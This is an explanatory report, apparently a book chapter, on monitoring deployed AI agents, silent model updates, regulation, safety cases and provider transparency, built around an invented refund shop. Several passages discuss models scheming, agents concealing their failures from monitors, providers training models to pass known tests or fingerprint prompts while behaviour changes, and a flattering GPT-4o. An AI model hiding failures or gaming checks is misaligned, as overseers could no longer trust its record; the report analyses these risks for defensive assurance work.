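This would suit the parts of an agent that its maker controls, such as prompts, retrieved documents and harness code, but it would suit a rented model less well. The maker could plan to adopt the provider's next snapshot but couldn't say much about it in advance, so the FDA would have to rely almost entirely on the tests. If the new snapshot failed, the maker couldn't keep the old one once the provider had retired it. After a silent update, patients would be using the changed device before anyone had run the protocol. A maker that wanted such a plan would probably have to run an open-weight model itself or find a provider willing to freeze the whole serving system by contract.

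The AI Act has a looser version of this idea. Providers can list planned changes in their original assessment, and must then describe them in the instructions for use. For most Annex III uses, however, no regulator reviews the list beforehand.

### Guidance from the United States, Singapore and the UK

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance but doesn't regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers the whole life of a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after release. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out principles for managing model risk in its statement SS1/23, in effect since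 May 2024.

| Document | Does it bind? | Record it calls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's risk framework | No | A monitoring plan that includes incident response, changes and decommissioning |
| NIST's monitoring report | No | None, since it describes problems and sets no requirements |
| Singapore's framework | No, though existing laws still apply | An identity for each agent, and logs that support continuous monitoring |
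| SS1/23 | It sets out what supervisors expect from banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital | An inventory of models, with validation and monitoring results |

The NIST monitoring report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society. The refund shop's success rate belongs to the first kind and could stay at 90% while the system got worse in the other five areas.

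Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and some didn't know what to do once they had detected an anomaly. They also had trouble sharing information. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, and privacy promises to those customers can prevent a deployer from sharing its logs. Workshop remarks don't show how common each problem is, but these suggest that many companies will have to write monitoring plans without an accepted method when Article 72 starts to matter. The Commission has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk requirements apply, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments dropped an earlier plan to make a template binding.

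NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In early 2026 it asked for comments on how to secure them and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as immature and warn of a privacy risk. An identifier may reveal nothing about the user by itself, but a third party could work out who the user was by combining it with the times and details in an incident report.

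Singapore's framework is more practical. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before release, requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and rolling agents out gradually. It also advises companies to assign responsibility to named people and to tell users what an agent can do. The refund shop's £100 approval rule and staged rollout already follow much of this advice.

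SS1/23 doesn't apply to the shop, but it shows what stricter supervision involves. A bank has to make a senior manager responsible for model risk, list its models with their purposes and limitations, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor how they perform. These requirements also cover models bought from outside suppliers. A bank that reached a model through an alias would struggle to keep its list accurate. Banks also can't inspect a closed model's weights or training data, so validation has to rely mainly on testing its outputs.

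### Three triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation

Terms such as "substantial modification" leave a lot to judgement. For changes made by model providers, Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these terms with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Fully re-evaluate the model and possibly reconsider its legal status |
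| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it needs no measurement. It would have covered the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, but not Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, because compilers aren't on the list. Only a drift test might have caught that fault. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have passed a capability test that didn't measure flattery.

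Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and don't settle which behaviours matter or how much drift should count. They expect providers to contest the numbers because disclosure costs money and invites audits. Low thresholds are also expensive to enforce, because detecting a small change takes thousands of runs. A high threshold lets small changes add up, since five updates that each cut refusals by two points would all stay under a five-point limit. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, rather than the one just before it, would solve that problem.

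Providers could also train their models to do well on the official tests while the models' behaviour changed outside those tests. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. Their proposal doesn't yet cover open-weight models, which anyone can modify after release. Because many providers' terms restrict benchmarking, Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

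## How far can operating records support a claim that a system is safe?

The refund shop has test results, permission settings, traces and a list of incidents. It could use these to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes their parts. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system, *evidence* establishes facts (a test result, for example), and the *argument* is the reasoning from those facts to the claim.

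### A safety case for unauthorised refunds

Suppose the shop claims that under release 50, fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised refund. A refund is unauthorised if the shop's rules forbid it, or if it is above £100 and no employee approved it.

The argument covers large and small refunds separately. A gateway blocks any refund above £100 that an employee hasn't approved, and employees reject the bad ones they see. Refunds of £100 or less go out automatically, so the shop has to show that the policy agent rarely approves one it shouldn't. The evidence in this table is invented.

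| Step in the argument | Evidence | Changes that would invalidate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refund above £100 goes out without approval | Gateway settings; 200 test attempts, all blocked | New credentials, a second payment tool, a different limit |
| Employees reject bad refunds | 50 planted bad refunds, all rejected | Heavier workload, new staff, a redesigned approval screen |
| The policy agent rarely approves a small refund that the rules forbid | Repeated trials on the regression set | New model, prompt, rules or memory; a silent update |
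| The logs include every refund | Nightly comparison with the payment company's records | New tracing software; a payment route outside the harness |
| No unauthorised refund in 30,000 live requests | Incident list; staff audit of refunds | Any change above; new products or customers; a less thorough audit |

The first step is the most reliable because it works whatever the model does. Abbas and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for customer support, where an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue it without a separate check. The third step is the least reliable because the provider can invalidate it without telling the shop.

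A change in the last column removes a reason to believe the claim until someone gathers new evidence, though the claim may still be true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about shifts in a system's inputs, which may be harmless but can invalidate the data an alarm threshold is based on.

The shop also chose its own standard of safety. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, a system is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this gives the case's writers a lot of latitude. At 2,000 requests a day, one unauthorised refund per 10,000 requests adds up to about 73 a year. A shop might accept that for refunds on kettles, but a bank couldn't accept the same rate of unauthorised loans.

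### Safety cases that change with the system

Traditional safety cases assume that the product is fairly stable, that the evidence is stable and that people manage every change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that agents challenge all three assumptions, partly because AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. For example, if a model grader audits the shop's refunds, a new version of the grader invalidates the last step in the table.

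In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers revise throughout a system's life. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) surveys later versions, in which monitors check whether the designers' assumptions still hold and new evidence strengthens or weakens each claim. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems that connect monitoring to certification, so that a change in conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the most advanced AI models, still listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a research question.

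Lee and colleagues offer a template for the claim that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. It requires the following evidence:

- Engineers followed a formal procedure for the change.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks.
- Measurements from live use stay within limits that the team set in advance.
- An audit trail shows that someone revalidated and approved the revised case.

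For release 51, the shop could reuse its evidence about the gateway if the gateway had not changed, but it would need new test results for the policy agent.

The requirement about benchmarks is weaker than it sounds, because a small test can miss a real decline. If the success rate fell from 90% to 87% and the shop ran 100 separate tasks on each version, about 90% of such tests would find no statistically significant decline. Under the template, a test that was too small would then count as evidence of safety. A *non-inferiority test*, which Lee and colleagues use elsewhere, avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any decline is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

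Even a carefully written safety case can leave unclear when it stops applying. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind had extended its conclusion to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and lacked measurable criteria. They wanted explicit conditions for reassessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment, and a process for using near misses to update the risk estimate.

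They also noted that DeepMind's own work could undermine the case, which relied partly on the model's limited *situational awareness*, its understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. Developers have commercial reasons to improve situational awareness because it helps an agent complete tasks without supervision.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had evaluated only the language model, whereas they modelled the deployed system as 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who supervise it. They had little contact with DeepMind and saw none of its unpublished safety documents, so some of the gaps may exist only in the public version of the case. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

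### Safety performance indicators

The UL 4600 standard requires companies to keep checking their safety cases against data from the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to check one claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators detect earlier signs of trouble, such as a vehicle's fail-safe activating unexpectedly. The standard does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

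The refund shop could use these four:

| Indicator | Type | Threshold | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed unauthorised refunds | Lagging | 1 in 10,000 requests | The overall claim |
| Proposed refunds that employees reject | Leading | 2% | The policy agent rarely approves forbidden refunds |
| Median time spent on an approval | Leading | Under 20 seconds | Employees reject bad refunds |
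| Payments with no matching trace | Leading | Any | The logs include every refund |

If a measurement crosses its threshold, the standard treats the linked claim as violated. But a claim can also fail while its indicator looks normal. For example, an employee might spend a full minute on every approval and still miss the bad ones. The rejection rate could also fall because employees had stopped reading, which would look as if the policy agent had improved.

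UL 4600 also requires teams to record which configuration each measurement came from, and to consider after a software update whether the indicators need to change. For the shop, the first requirement means storing the release manifest's identifier with every measurement. A vehicle company that finds a violation might reduce speeds, restrict where the vehicles drive or ground the fleet. The shop could lower its £100 limit, stop automatic refunds for one type of product or switch off the payment agent.

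Ratiu and colleagues add *meta-indicators*, which measure whether the indicators work. One flags a loss that no lower-level indicator had predicted. Another flags new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the last ones. The researchers call their proposal initial work and report no trial, so it's unknown how many losses it would prevent.

### Thirty thousand requests without an incident

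The shop handles 30,000 requests in 15 days. If the true rate of unauthorised refunds is p and the requests are independent, the chance of no incident in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 30,000, this 95% upper bound is one in 10,000, just enough to support the shop's claim. If the shop then discovered one unauthorised refund among those requests, the bound would rise to about one in 6,300. The true rate could still be below one in 10,000, but the shop could no longer claim that with 95% confidence from this record.

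The calculation assumes that the requests are comparable and independent, and that someone would have noticed any incident. Lee and colleagues warn that statistical arguments in safety cases are sensitive to assumptions of independence and a constant rate. The table shows how the bound changes for the same 30,000 clean requests.

| Situation | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| All assumptions hold | 1 in 10,000 |
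| The model changed after 15,000 requests | 1 in 5,000 for the new model |
| Furniture claims grow from 1% to 50% of requests | 1 in 200 for future requests |
| The shop discovers half of all incidents | 1 in 5,000 |
| The shop discovers a tenth of all incidents | 1 in 1,000 |
| The shop discovers none | No bound |

If the model changes halfway, only the second 15,000 requests are direct evidence about the new one. On the day of the change, the shop has no such requests yet and has to rely on its tests and its gateway. The older requests are still useful evidence about parts that stayed the same, such as the approval process.

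A change in what users ask for can cause more errors than a new model. Suppose only 300 of the 30,000 requests concerned furniture. Even if the agent made no errors on those 300, its error rate on furniture claims could still be about 1%. If furniture claims grow to half of all traffic, the overall error rate could be 0.5%, even though nobody has changed the agent.

If the shop would discover only a share d of incidents, the bound rises to p ≈ 3/(nd). The shop can estimate d by planting bad refunds and measuring the share its auditors find. If it plants 50 and they find them all, d is probably at least 94%. But engineers can only plant faults they have thought of, and auditors may be much worse at finding other kinds.

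Requests are also not independent if they share a cause of failure. A bad rebuild of the retrieval index, for example, might affect every request that day. The shop would then have 15 independent observations, one per day, and 15 clean days are compatible with about one bad day in every five or six.

For rarer harms, the shop may never collect enough data. Showing that an event happens less than once in a million requests takes three million requests without one, or about four years at the shop's volume. The shop would probably have to change models several times in that period. A provider with far more traffic could collect the data in a day, but would find it much harder to check that every request was clean.

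### The Silent Updates Scorecard

A safety case often cites the model provider's own evaluations, which help only if they were done on the model the deployer uses. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines whether outsiders can check this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring.

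| What the public can find | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of what each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that a safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9, in part |
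| A way to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

The scorecard also covers seven companies that host other developers' models: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Fireworks AI met two of the four criteria for hosts, and the other six each met three.

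OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the gap. Its 40-page safety report gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced which result. Anthropic earned its partial credit by reporting that its Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't describe the model that customers use.

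One person scored the providers, using criteria fixed in advance and more than 270 pieces of recorded evidence. A co-author audited the evidence but did not score the providers independently, so the exact totals are less dependable than the broad pattern. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The zeros are more dependable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. Even so, a provider that scored zero may still serve the same model it tested, since the score only records that they found no public proof.

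### Tying a safety claim to one system

Content hashes, such as those Replicate uses to name its deployments, partly solve this problem. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results, and a deployer can later request the version with that hash.

The deployer still has to trust the host to run the files the hash identifies. The hash also doesn't cover the shop's own prompts, tools and memory, which need a release manifest. A closed provider could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, but outsiders couldn't check that it matches the model answering their requests.

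Ristea and Mavroudis put the problem in more general terms. They argue that a safety claim about a hosted model consists of two assertions: that some configuration passed an evaluation, and that people who use the model's name now reach that configuration. Write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i leads to in circumstances c, such as a particular date, region and customer. The name is *stable* over a set of circumstances C if

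r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

where s is one fixed configuration. A claim is *bound* if it uses a name that is stable wherever people will rely on the claim. An *unbound* claim may be perfectly true of the system that somebody tested, but later users can't tell whether it applies to theirs.

Claims that aren't tied to a specific version of a system also cause trouble for regulators. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which was meant to fix the problem.

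Their main evidence is OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, whose value kept changing even for dated snapshots. They kept the settings, account and location the same, so the variation came from OpenAI's side. The field seems to carry some information about the model, although no single value identifies a snapshot. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot, 94% of that snapshot's total, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other name.

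This evidence shows that the field can't bind a safety claim, but it doesn't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what a new value means, and some new values may reflect harmless hardware changes. If every such change made a claim unbound, hardly any claim about a hosted model would stay bound. Ristea and Mavroudis count only "materially different" configurations, so someone still has to decide which differences are material.

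They suggest two remedies. With *cryptographic attestation*, the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings, so any change to the configuration changes the record. This gives strong proof, but it needs the provider's cooperation and infrastructure that doesn't yet exist for commercial AI at scale. With *behavioural fingerprinting*, an outsider sends test prompts and compares the answers with earlier ones, as in drift detection. This works without the provider's help but gives only probabilistic evidence, and a provider could defeat it by training a changed model to give the old answers to known prompts.

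### The dispute over operating evidence

Hardly anyone thinks operators should ignore their records. The disagreement is about how much a good record can prove.

Some people consider operating evidence indispensable because tests before release can't cover everything customers will write or an agent will store in memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent which retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. It calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. The Claude Code bug in sessions left idle for an hour also supports the case for operating evidence, since Anthropic's tests missed it and users noticed it. Tests of the model also can't show whether employees still read refund requests before approving them.

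Sceptics reply that a clean record is weak evidence about rare or severe failures. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats monitoring a system in use as necessary, but not as a substitute for evidence from requirements, simulation and audits. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software release in August 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The earlier software's record was no evidence about the new release, however long it had run without trouble.

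A clean record is even weaker evidence if an agent can conceal its failures. Suppose an agent either has a certain fault or doesn't, and the fault would cause an incident in one request in 10,000. If the operator would notice every incident, a faulty agent would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 requests with a clean record, so a clean record cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of 20. If the operator would notice only half of the incidents, the factor is about 4.5. If the agent hides every incident, a clean record is equally likely with or without the fault, so the odds don't change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

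The value of a clean record therefore depends on the kind of failure. For common, visible mistakes, such as refusing a valid claim, live records are probably better evidence than any test set. For a rare and very large loss, the shop should rely mainly on limits that hold even if the model misbehaves, such as those the gateway enforces. For concealed failures, the shop needs records that the agent can't influence, including the payment company's, and tests designed to elicit misbehavior.

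A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence, and OpenAI is working towards such cases for its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to deployment through model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If the refund shop's provider published a safety case, the shop could cite it as evidence about the model behind its agents. The shop would still have to show that the case covers the version it uses, and make its own safety argument about the refunds.
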